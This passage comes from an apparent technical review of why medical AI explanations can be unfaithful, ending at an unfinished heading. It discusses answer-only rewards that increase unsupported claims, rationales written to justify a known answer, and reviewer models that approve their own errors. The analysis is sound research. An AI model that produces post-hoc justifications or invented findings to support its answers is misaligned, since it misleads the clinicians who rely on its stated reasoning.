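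Checking the stated reasons helps least when the explanation omits the deciding cue and the reasons it gives leave room for doubt. Suppose a doctor wrongly records pneumonia, and later notes copy the diagnosis. A model reads the notes, answers "pneumonia", and cites the patient's fever and a shadow on the X-ray. Both findings are real, but they also fit other diseases. The next doctor confirms them and treats the model's answer as a second opinion, though it only repeats the first. Confirming the findings doesn't reveal this, because the explanation never mentions that the model relied on the notes.

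Faithfulness also matters more when a hospital is choosing a model than when a doctor is checking one answer. Zafar and colleagues warn that a model can pass standard tests by using patterns in the report text, such as links between demographics and disease, and then fail in practice. Its explanations might pass review case by case at one hospital without showing that its answers will get worse at another where those patterns differ.

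## How training and step-by-step writing produce these faults

Models acquire many of these faults in training, and writing out steps can add more. Researchers have tested some of the causes by changing one part of the training and comparing the results. Others are inferred from how training works.

### Learning the usual answer

A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. For each word, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

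loss = −log P(correct next word | image, question, earlier words)

The loss falls whenever the model gives the correct word a higher probability, whatever the reason. Suppose 90% of the training answers to "Is there a collapsed lung?" are "no". A model that treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely has an average loss of 0.69. A model that ignores the images and always gives "no" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33. Reading every image perfectly would bring the loss to 0, so a model can achieve more than half of the possible improvement without using the images. It can likewise lower its loss on explanations by predicting the findings that usually accompany an answer.

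This account is an inference for the initial training of large models, but some experimental evidence supports it for later training on medical questions. Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to reproduce the answers to 10,000 medical image questions. On 2,000 other questions, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.8%, which is within the margin of error, but the share of answers that changed when a different image replaced the right one fell by 5.6 percentage points.

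One of these questions asked what an image showed, and the correct answer was hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Before training, the model chose hydrocephalus only when it had the right image. After training, it also chose hydrocephalus when it had a different image or no image, and even with no image it wrote that the image showed hydrocephalus.

### Explanations written towards a known answer

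Developers often give the correct answer to the model that writes synthetic rationales, as the S-Chain team did with GPT-4.1. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) describes training a model to find regions in medical images, using rationales from a pipeline that was given the box marking the correct region. The researchers argue that a rationale written without the box might support the wrong region and train the student model to reason fluently towards wrong answers. They accept that providing the box means some rationales may be justifications after the fact.

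A model that has been told the answer will often defend it even when it is wrong. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), researchers replaced the correct answers to 44 multiple-choice science questions with random wrong ones. The model's reasoning led to the planted answer 59.1% of the time. Telling the model not to mention the answer doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this instruction removed wording borrowed from the answer but made the course of the reasoning depend more on the answer, since the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

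*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that student models trained on mathematics explanations that were written with the answer already known tended to state an answer early and then argue for it, even though they had not been given the answer themselves.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how such rationales affect a student model's predictions. The students had to predict from a person's health history whether they would develop dementia within five years. A model that knew the outcome wrote the training rationales. The researchers then trained students to give only the prediction, the rationale followed by the prediction, or the prediction followed by the same rationale.

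The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who develops dementia above a random person who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Student | Prediction only | Rationale first | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

In a wider comparison of 504 combinations of settings, student models trained only on predictions averaged 0.734, while those that wrote a free-form rationale first averaged 0.604. Poor rationales don't seem to explain the gap, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly for accuracy and for keeping to the record, and the same text did no harm when it came after the prediction.

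Su and colleagues suggest that the problem is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the student's prediction follows a rationale from a model that knew the outcome, but in use it follows the student's own rationale, which may be misleading. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the study didn't test training rationales written without knowledge of the outcome. Perhaps any rationale placed before the prediction would have made the prediction worse.

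### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher, and there is direct evidence that students copy their teachers' mistakes. *HuluOPD* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distilled five specialist models, for fields such as ultrasound and dental imaging, into each of two smaller students without an answer key. When teacher and student were both wrong, the students chose the teacher's wrong option in 72% and 65% of cases, up from 55% and 44% before training. Even so, the students gained about ten times as much accuracy from their teachers as they lost.

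That study scored answers, but explanations can get worse while answers improve. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's explanations of MedQA questions. They used a model to check each step of Qwen3-8B's explanations for factual errors, and two clinical experts independently labelled a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

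| Measure | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (majority of 64 attempts) | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps with an error, model judge | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, first expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Steps with an error, second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

On one question, the student chose the correct option both before and after training, but only the trained version confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

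The student can't have copied most of these errors from its teacher, because it made far more of them than the teacher did. Jiang and colleagues propose that the student learns to write like an expert without gaining the knowledge to get each claim right. The share of steps with errors rose most among those that proposed or weighed diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. But Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, made fewer errors after the same kind of training, as did the student in the ClinHallu experiment.

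Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the answer-shown explanations contributed. The teacher had seen the correct option for only 4.3% of the training explanations, but retraining the student without them shrank the rise in step errors on 500 test questions by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. However, the teacher saw the answer only for questions it had trouble getting right on its own, so removing those explanations also removed many of the hardest questions, which could also have reduced the errors.

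### Selecting explanations by their answers

Developers commonly filter synthetic rationales by keeping those that reach the correct answer. Suppose a model writes 100 rationales, 60 sound and 40 unsound, and the sound ones reach the correct answer 95% of the time and the unsound ones 40% of the time. The filter would then keep 57 sound rationales and 16 unsound ones.

| Rationales | Written | Share with the right answer | Kept |
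|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Unsound | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| All | 100 | 73% | 73 |

The filter keeps 73 rationales, of which 16 (22%) are unsound, down from 40% before filtering. But a developer who assumes that a right answer means good reasoning will train on all 16.

The result depends heavily on how often unsound rationales reach the right answer. If they did so 70% of the time, as they might on yes/no questions with a predictable answer, the filter would keep 85 rationales, of which 28 (33%) would be unsound. Running the same filter again would remove none of them. Asking the model to retry hard questions until it gets them right can let more unsound rationales through, since every retry is another chance to guess.

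Real explanations show the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues found that, on the 784 questions their student model answered correctly both before and after training, the share of steps with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter that checks only final answers would have missed this increase.

### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning can apply the same kind of selection during training. The model writes several responses to a question, and software gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, each response then receives an advantage:

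advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73. Training makes the text of responses with a positive advantage more likely, so it reinforces an invented finding in a correct response as much as a real one.

This matters more because, according to *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026), the reward mostly makes models more consistent at giving answers they could already reach, rather than teaching them new medical skills. Some of the improvement doesn't require real training images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) replaced every training image in a set of geometry problems with a grey one. When tested with real images, the smaller model still showed about half the usual gain, and the larger model nearly four fifths.

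The clearest experimental result on medical models comes from *MedAgent-R1*, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) took one trained model and continued its training with different rewards. They counted a claim as unsupported if it had no citation or if the cited text didn't back it.

| Training | Correct answers | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
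| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reward for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding a model only for correct answers nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. A stricter reward, which gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim's citation supported that claim, did not reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved texts with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by 17 points under the stricter reward but by only 5 under the answer-only reward. The answer-only model had evidently been answering largely from memory and hardly using the texts it cited.

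These figures measure grounding, not factual accuracy. A model judge did the counting, but physicians who checked its labels largely agreed with it.

The evidence is weaker for images. *Beyond Accuracy* compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the version rewarded on image questions. After training, the share of answers that changed when a random image replaced the real one fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The share of responses that described the image yet gave the same answer with both images rose from 38% to 43%. Some of those unchanged answers were probably right, since two scans can both be normal. Zafar and colleagues later reported that the model's small gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

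Wang's experiment is a counterexample. After the training described above, an answer-only reward changed accuracy by just 0.2 points and barely changed how much the model depended on images. But the selected version had trained on only 500 questions, and its training responses contained only an answer, so there were no explanations the reward could have distorted.

### How an early misreading spreads

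A model that answers directly goes from the image and question to the answer in one step. A model that writes out its reasoning usually describes the image first, and each later word depends on that description:

P(description and reasoning) = P(description | image, question) × P(reasoning | image, question, description)

Suppose a fold of skin on a chest X-ray looks a little like the edge of a collapsed lung. The model might give a 60% probability to a skin fold and 40% to a lung edge. If it then writes "the edge of the lung is visible", the text no longer shows that uncertainty. The next steps may estimate the size of the collapse and recommend a drain, and each can follow logically from the one before. The model still has access to the image, but earlier research suggests that models attend to it less as the text grows.

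A model's wrong answer can come before the false description that supports it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied general-purpose models and could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote its first step. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support that answer, and at other times stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. To find out whether the false description or the wrong answer came first in a medical explanation, researchers have to change the images or text given to the model.

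### "Better Eyes, Better Thoughts"

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (March 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues first measured whether writing out steps helps models answer questions about medical images. They tested seven models on five question sets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA. One prompt asked for a single word or phrase, and the other asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets.

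| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, where accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points. The same prompt raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five general question sets, which covered subjects such as science diagrams and mathematics.

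Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to poor perception of medical images, which the written steps make worse. To test this, they gradually blurred the OmniMedVQA images. Step-by-step accuracy fell faster than direct accuracy, and it also fell further when the image was black or missing. They think direct answers held up better partly because the models were guessing from the wording of the questions. Refusals to answer, which lowered GPT-4o's score on the Italian exam questions, could also explain some of the difference.

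They then gave four models visual help on SLAKE by adding the coordinates of a box around the relevant region, a stronger model's description of the image, or both.

| Model | Direct, no help | Direct, both aids | Steps, no help | Steps, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 84.4% | 66.2% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 85.1% | 68.7% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 85.6% | 75.8% | 85.8% |
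| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 88.5% | 63.2% | 77.9% |

The aids helped step-by-step answers more than direct ones for all four models. A description alone raised step-by-step accuracy by 15.1 points for Qwen3-VL but only 2.7 for Lingshu, which gained more from the box. Incorrect boxes and descriptions sharply lowered step-by-step accuracy, so the models were using the information.

This is good experimental evidence that bad visual information causes much of the loss. It is weaker evidence that the models' reasoning is otherwise sound, because a good description may state the answer, and the model then only has to copy it. With both aids, writing out steps was also practically tied with answering directly for the first three models, at most 0.2 points better, although Wu and colleagues call this a reversal.

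Poor perception doesn't fully explain Hulu-Med's results either, since even with both aids its step-by-step answers scored more than 10 points below its direct ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that its direct answers rely more on patterns in medical language. Medical training on short answers may also leave a model poorly prepared to write long ones. The prompts also request different forms of answer, and a single word or phrase may match a short answer key more easily.

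### When writing out steps helps

Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons. Both studies scored answers, so a difference in what they counted doesn't explain the conflict.

The tasks are very different, however. Kim and colleagues used text questions, so their models had no image to misread. Checking an answer again also helps on their reasoning tasks, and writing out steps lets a model compare a proposed answer with information it has learned. Many image questions are only about what is visible, so extra steps add chances for error and little useful inference. This explanation fits Kim and colleagues' memory tasks less well, because reasoning can't supply an article title that the model never learned.

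The near tie on SLAKE supports this view. Accurate visual information removed most of the harm from writing out steps, but the questions required little reasoning, so the steps barely helped. A stronger test would use image questions that need several inferences and compare both prompts with and without an accurate description. If this view is right, step-by-step answers should do clearly better once the model has the description.

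Writing out reasoning steps doesn't by itself guarantee a benefit. In Su and colleagues' dementia task, asking untrained models to reason step by step raised the average ROC-AUC only from 0.552 to 0.563. The records contained many weak risk factors, and no short chain of inferences led from them to the outcome. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports more hallucinations from models that reason before answering (68.7%) than from other models (64.7%), and describes false premises in early steps carrying over into later ones. But the comparison is between different models, so it can't show how the reasoning models would have performed without the steps.

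The 86.4% figure also measures how often hallucinations fell, not by how much. A method that reduced them slightly in many cases but increased them greatly in a few could score just as well.

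## Review and rewriting by a second model

Filtering by the final answer lets some bad rationales through, so the rationales themselves need checking. Many developers use a model to review each rationale and either approve or replace it. This works only if the reviewer detects errors missed by the model that generated the rationale, and in several well-known systems the same model does both.

### How MedCoT works

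MedCoT, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known hierarchical method for questions about medical images. Each question passes through three "specialists".

1. The Initial Specialist receives the image, the question and any answer options, and writes a rationale step by step.
2. The Follow-up Specialist receives the same material plus the rationale, and judges whether the rationale is valid. It keeps a valid rationale and rewrites an invalid one. It also writes a caption describing the image.
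3. The Diagnostic Specialist receives the image, the question, the reviewed rationale and the caption, and gives the answer.

If R₁ is the first rationale and R₂ the reviewed one, the keep-or-rewrite rule is:

R₂ = R₁, if the reviewer judges R₁ effective

R₂ = a new rationale written from the image and text, if the reviewer judges R₁ ineffective

The actual instructions differ slightly from this rule. They require the reviewer to "summarize and refine" even an effective rationale, so an approved text can still change.

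All three specialists are models. Gemini Pro 1.5 serves as the first two, with different instructions for each. The third is a much smaller network of about 256 million parameters, which Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce the correct answers. No doctor writes or reviews the rationales at any stage, although Le-Duc and colleagues label them "human-verified".

### The final "vote"

Liu and colleagues write that the Diagnostic Specialist reaches its answer through a vote among experts, which are small subnetworks inside the model. This arrangement is known as a mixture of experts. For each input, the model scores the subnetworks and uses only the *k* with the highest scores. Of the settings they tried, *k* = 2 worked best on all four question sets.

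The scores *v* determine how much weight each selected subnetwork gets, and the model then averages their outputs *E*:

wᵢ = exp(vᵢ) ÷ [exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₖ)]

combined output = w₁E₁ + … + wₖEₖ

A further function squeezes the combined output into a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between text and image:

fused features = (1 − λ) × text features + λ × image features

Suppose the two selected subnetworks have scores of 1 and 0, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs for one feature are 2 and −1, the combined output is 1.19 and λ is 0.77, so that feature comes 77% from the image and 23% from the text. The model repeats this for every feature and then writes an answer from the result.

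The "Feature-level Majority Vote" described by Liu and colleagues is a weighted average. Neither subnetwork produces its own answer that could be outvoted, and two that disagreed could not form a majority anyway. The name could mislead readers into thinking that several independent judges supported the diagnosis.

### What the ablation measures

To find out what each component contributes, Liu and colleagues removed the Follow-up Specialist, the mixture of experts, or both. The table shows the results on the VQA-RAD questions that have a fixed set of answers. There are 272 of these questions, since the reviewer's recorded verdicts add up to that number and each percentage equals a whole number of questions out of 272.

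| Follow-up Specialist | Mixture of experts | Correct answers | Number of 272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 77.57% | 211 |
| Yes | No | 82.72% | 225 |
| No | Yes | 80.88% | 220 |
| Yes | Yes | 87.50% | 238 |

With the mixture of experts in place, the Follow-up Specialist adds 6.62 points, or 18 questions. On the English questions in SLAKE, it adds 3.61 points.

These gains may not be due to review, because the Follow-up Specialist also writes the captions and the ablation doesn't separate the two jobs. A caption gives the small final network a far larger model's description of the image, which could help even without any review of the rationale.

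The verdicts are another reason to doubt that rewriting the rejected rationales explains the whole gain. On VQA-RAD, the reviewer rejected only 18 of the 272 rationales and gave no clear verdict on 11 more. The gain was, by coincidence, also 18 questions, so rewriting could explain all of it only if every rewrite turned a wrong answer into a right one. More likely, some of the gain came from the captions, from the summarised versions of approved rationales, or from training the final network on reviewed text. Running the system with review but no captions, and then with captions but no review, would show how much each contributes.

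Liu and colleagues also had Gemini answer the questions itself, using either the first rationale or the reviewed one. The reviewed rationale helped modestly on most of the four question sets, but the result on SLAKE was disappointing. The researchers suspect that the reviewer sometimes hallucinated and replaced a sound rationale with a wrong one.

All of these tests score answers, so they can't show whether review improves the rationales. To find that out, radiologists would have to grade the rationales from before and after review without knowing which were which.

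### One error caught and one shared

The MedCoT paper presents one case where the method succeeds and one where it fails. In the first, the Initial Specialist described fluid in a brain scan that contained none, and drew a wrong conclusion from it. The Follow-up Specialist wrote that no clear fluid was visible, and the Diagnostic Specialist then answered correctly.

In the second, the question was whether a patient had pneumomediastinum, air in the space between the lungs. The Initial Specialist answered yes. Its rationale, as printed, defines a collapsed lung and pneumomediastinum, states that seeing air in that space would establish the diagnosis, and then asserts that the patient has it, without describing any air in this patient's image. The Follow-up Specialist called the rationale "effective" and repeated the definitions, and the final answer was wrong.

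The definitions are accurate, but the rationale moves from "if you see air" to "the patient has it" without reporting an observation. A reviewer who checked only the medical facts would find nothing to correct. A reviewer could have caught the fault by asking where the air was, which requires no skill in reading X-rays.

The reviewer also approved most rationales. It rated 89% of the VQA-RAD rationales effective, although Gemini working alone answered only 60% of those questions correctly. These figures imply that at least 79 of the questions Gemini got wrong had an approved rationale. A wrong answer doesn't prove the rationale was flawed, but a reviewer that approves nearly all rationales can't be catching most of the errors.

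### How much a reviewer can remove

An invented example shows why the reviewer's ability to spot errors matters so much. Suppose a model writes 100 rationales, 30 of them flawed. The reviewer flags some of the flawed ones and mistakenly flags 10% of the sound ones. It rewrites everything it flags, and 30% of the rewrites are flawed. The table compares a reviewer that flags 60% of the flawed rationales with one that shares the writer's blind spots and flags only 20%.

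| | Flags 60% of flaws | Flags 20% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed rationales flagged | 18 | 6 |
| Sound rationales flagged | 7 | 7 |
| Total rewritten | 25 | 13 |
| Flawed rewrites | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Flawed rationales missed | 12 | 24 |
| Flawed rationales at the end | 19.5 | 27.9 |

The first reviewer removes about a third of the flaws and the second removes only 7% of them, but all 100 rationales can now be labeled "reviewed".

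Rewriting can also increase the number of flawed rationales. It reduces that number only if the rewrites are flawed less often than the flagged rationales they replace. For the first reviewer, 18 of the 25 flagged rationales were flawed, so rewriting helps if fewer than 72% of the rewrites are flawed. For the second, the limit is 46%.

The example is optimistic in assuming that a flawed rationale is as easy to rewrite well as a sound one, since a model that misread an image once may misread it again. If 79% of the flawed rationales that the first reviewer flagged were still flawed after rewriting, the final total would be 28.3, even though the reviewer had caught 60% of the flaws.

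### Evidence for shared errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied six small open models on five sets of medical image questions, including VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether its own answers were correct. When the models retried the questions they had answered wrongly, without seeing their first attempts, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

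The models were also poor judges of their own answers, accepting 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Calculating from the study's main results table gives a slightly higher figure, 73%, and an acceptance rate of about 84% for right answers. An approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same question set and task type, 66.4% of the mistaken approvals and 70.4% of the correct ones survived. Some should survive, because two similar scans can share a finding. But if the correct approvals had depended on details of the right image and the mistaken ones had not, the swap should have removed a much larger share of the correct approvals than of the mistaken ones.

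High approval rates could mean that the models approve almost anything. To test specifically for shared errors, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without revealing which model had written them. They then used a statistical model to account for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each model's errors were.

All six models still accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance (the number accepted divided by the number rejected) were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for their own errors. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

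This is the best evidence against having one model write and review, as MedCoT does with Gemini. But the models judged answers without rationales, so the experiment doesn't show how they would judge a rationale, which gives a reviewer more to examine but also more to be persuaded by. The models also had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may be better judges. A text-only judge determined which answers counted as correct, but a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled answers, so mislabelled answers can't explain much of the effect.

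### Does a different reviewer solve the problem?

If models are especially likely to miss their own errors, one remedy is to have a different model review the output. The crossed experiment supports this, but it doesn't measure how many errors a pair of models would catch together.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured this in software rather than medicine. The study used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. The reviewers were Claude itself in a new session and three models from other developers.

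| Two reviews by | Planted errors found, of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 21 more errors for the same number of reviews, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference of 4.1 points could be due to chance. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

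Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Models from different companies can share weaknesses because they often learn from similar text. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so stronger reviewers may not be more independent.

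The study is small, and it used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, but nobody checked the program's accuracy by hand. A medical version would need to make the same comparison on rationales with known faults and include two reviews by the stronger model.

### More rounds of self-correction

A model can also review its own work repeatedly. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on text questions. Each model wrote a rationale and an answer, reviewed them critically, and then either accepted them or wrote new ones, for up to ten rounds.

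| Question set | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Mini before | Mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 87.80% | 88.80% | 74.80% | 76.00% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.39% | 90.57% | 79.10% | 79.10% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 70.80% | 69.00% | 71.60% | 69.60% |

The changes were small. GPT-4o answered about 13 more questions correctly on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA, and nine fewer on PubMedQA. Extra rounds did not steadily improve the results.

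One reason is that the reviewer rarely objected. GPT-4o passed more than 85% of its first answers without revision on every question set. On PubMedQA, where 29% of those answers were wrong, it must have passed nearly half of the wrong ones, even if every objection was justified.

Repeated review can also entrench errors. Jin and colleagues had a model answer image questions over five turns, using the reviewer's verdict and explanation for each answer as feedback for the next. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. Depending on the question set, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right, while 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and had the reviewer's approval. A mistaken approval does more damage here than a missed correction because it leads the model to keep the wrong answer.

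### Choosing among several rationales

If a model can't reliably repair a rationale, it might still be able to pick the best of several. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *TAGS*, built a system for text questions in which one unmodified model plays every part:

1. One role works out which medical specialty the question belongs to.
2. A "generalist" and a "specialist" in that field each read similar solved questions from a large collection and write a rationale and an answer.
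3. The system looks for solved questions whose reasoning resembles these rationales, and both roles try again.
4. A scorer rates how well each of the four rationales supports its answer, from 0 to 5, and the answer with the highest rating wins.

The test used 862 hard questions from nine question sets, chosen largely because strong models usually got them wrong.

| Model | Alone | With similar solved questions only | Full system |
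|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 23.1% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2% | 35.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1% | – | 23.9% |

These gains are large, but much of the improvement does not come from review. Supplying similar solved questions accounts for about half of DeepSeek-R1's gain. Choosing questions that models had failed also makes the starting scores lower than they would be on a fresh set, so almost any second attempt will seem to help.

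Wu and colleagues tested the scorer separately, using Qwen2.5-7B on two of the question sets. Adding the scorer raised accuracy from 31.5% to 35.6% on one set and from 22.0% to 29.0% on the other. Across both sets, the model answered ten more of the 173 questions correctly, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

Self-correction also had unpredictable effects in the same study. Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18.0% to 26.9% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 27.2% to 23.7%.

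The scorer checks whether a rationale supports its answer, not whether the rationale is true, so a fluent argument from an invented finding can score a 5. The rationale in the pneumomediastinum case might well have scored highly because its definitions were accurate and its conclusion was firm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may have the same hallucinations and biases as the model that wrote the rationale, and that they measured only answers, not the quality of the reasoning.

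### Rejecting revisions that look worse

MedCoT has no way back if the reviewer replaces a good rationale with a bad one. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, added one in June 2026. Their system answers questions about hospital discharge summaries, and the same model carries out every step:

1. It answers the question.
2. It looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands.
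3. If it finds an error, the system retrieves an example from a similar patient's record, taken from a collection of another model's graded answers, and the model writes a new answer.
4. It checks the new answer for errors. If the new answer looks worse than the original, the system restores the original.

The researchers tested five open models on 962 questions, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer matched the reference. Because GPT-4o makes mistakes, they compared its verdicts with those of medical students on 100 answers and corrected the scores:

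corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

GPT-4o marked 95.4% of the correct answers as correct (the true-positive rate) and 15.4% of the wrong answers as correct (the false-positive rate).

| Model | Measured, before | Measured, after | Corrected, before | Corrected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 53.8% | 50.8% | 48.1% | 50.4% |
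| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 81.9% | 76.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 93.4% | 96.3% | 98.0% |

Liao and colleagues report significant gains for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5, but the corrected scores in the last column don't follow from the measured ones. Their formula gives 83.1% for DeepSeek instead of the reported 85.9%, and 96.5% for Qwen2.5 instead of 92.8%. For BioMistral it gives 44.3%, which is a loss instead of the reported gain. The corrected column shows what they call the best result for each model, so its scores may come from different runs. Four of the five models improved on both sets of figures, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The false-positive rate is also based on only 13 wrong answers.

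BioMistral's result shows that a model must already have some ability for self-review to work. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long discharge summary leaves little room for instructions and examples. BioMistral also tended to produce unrelated medical facts when asked to find a mistake.

The comparison doesn't include a version without the final check, so it can't show how much that check contributes. In the invented example above, even a perfect final check would help only a little. The first reviewer wrongly flagged seven sound rationales, and about two of their rewrites were flawed. Restoring those two originals would lower the final number of flawed rationales from 19.5 to 17.4. The 12 flawed rationales that the reviewer never flagged would remain, because the final check covers only revisions.

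The full procedure also took about three times as long as a single answer, for example 17 seconds instead of 5 for Qwen2.5.

### Asking the reviewer a narrower question

In both Med-HEAL and MedCoT, the reviewer answers a broad question about whether the output is good. Jin and colleagues tried asking a narrow question about a visible detail instead. Their method, MirageCheck, applies to answers that the model has already approved, and it has three steps.

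- Contrast: the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
- Measure: in a fresh conversation, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and records what it observes.
- Bind: the model decides which of the two answers the recorded observation supports. The approval stands only if it supports the first one.

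Suppose the first answer places a patch of fluid in the left lung and the second places it in the right. The neutral question would be "Which side is the fluid on?" Whoever answers it can't simply agree with the first answer, because they don't know what it was.

The next table compares this with other ways for a model to check its own answers. Its percentages are calculated from the averages Jin and colleagues report for six models and five question sets.

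| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 84% | 73% |
| Solve again without seeing the answer, then compare | 95% | 90% |
| Describe the image before seeing the answer, then judge | 74% | 59% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% |

Having the model solve the question again was the least useful check, because it usually repeated its mistake and then approved it. MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers than any other method. (The difference from the next-best method is 19 points when calculated from the table, but the paper's summary gives 14.6.) But MirageCheck also rejected 38% of the right answers, compared with 16% for direct judging. That may be acceptable if a doctor looks at every rejected answer. It is more of a problem if the system rewrites them automatically, because each rewrite could introduce a new error.

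The models started the five-turn loop at 41.20% accuracy, which fell to 38.58% with ordinary self-review but ended at 41.27% with MirageCheck. Better verdicts therefore prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement over the starting accuracy.

The method also failed to help on MedXpertQA, the most difficult of the five sets. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, MirageCheck scored 51.75%, compared with 50% for random verdicts, and none of the alternatives scored above 52.48%. ClinHallu's experiments suggest that the reason may be missing medical knowledge, which a model can't gain by looking at the image again. On that question set, supplying medical knowledge corrected more answers than supplying a better description of the image.

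## Explanations reviewed or written by doctors

A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first, so some developers have doctors correct a model's draft explanations or write the explanations themselves. Correcting is quicker, but the reviewer starts from fluent text that may already seem right. Writing yields smaller collections, but each observation comes from someone who looked at the patient's data.

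Both kinds of collection get the label "expert-verified", which doesn't tell a reader what anyone checked.

### From 3,621 exam questions to 31,247 explanations

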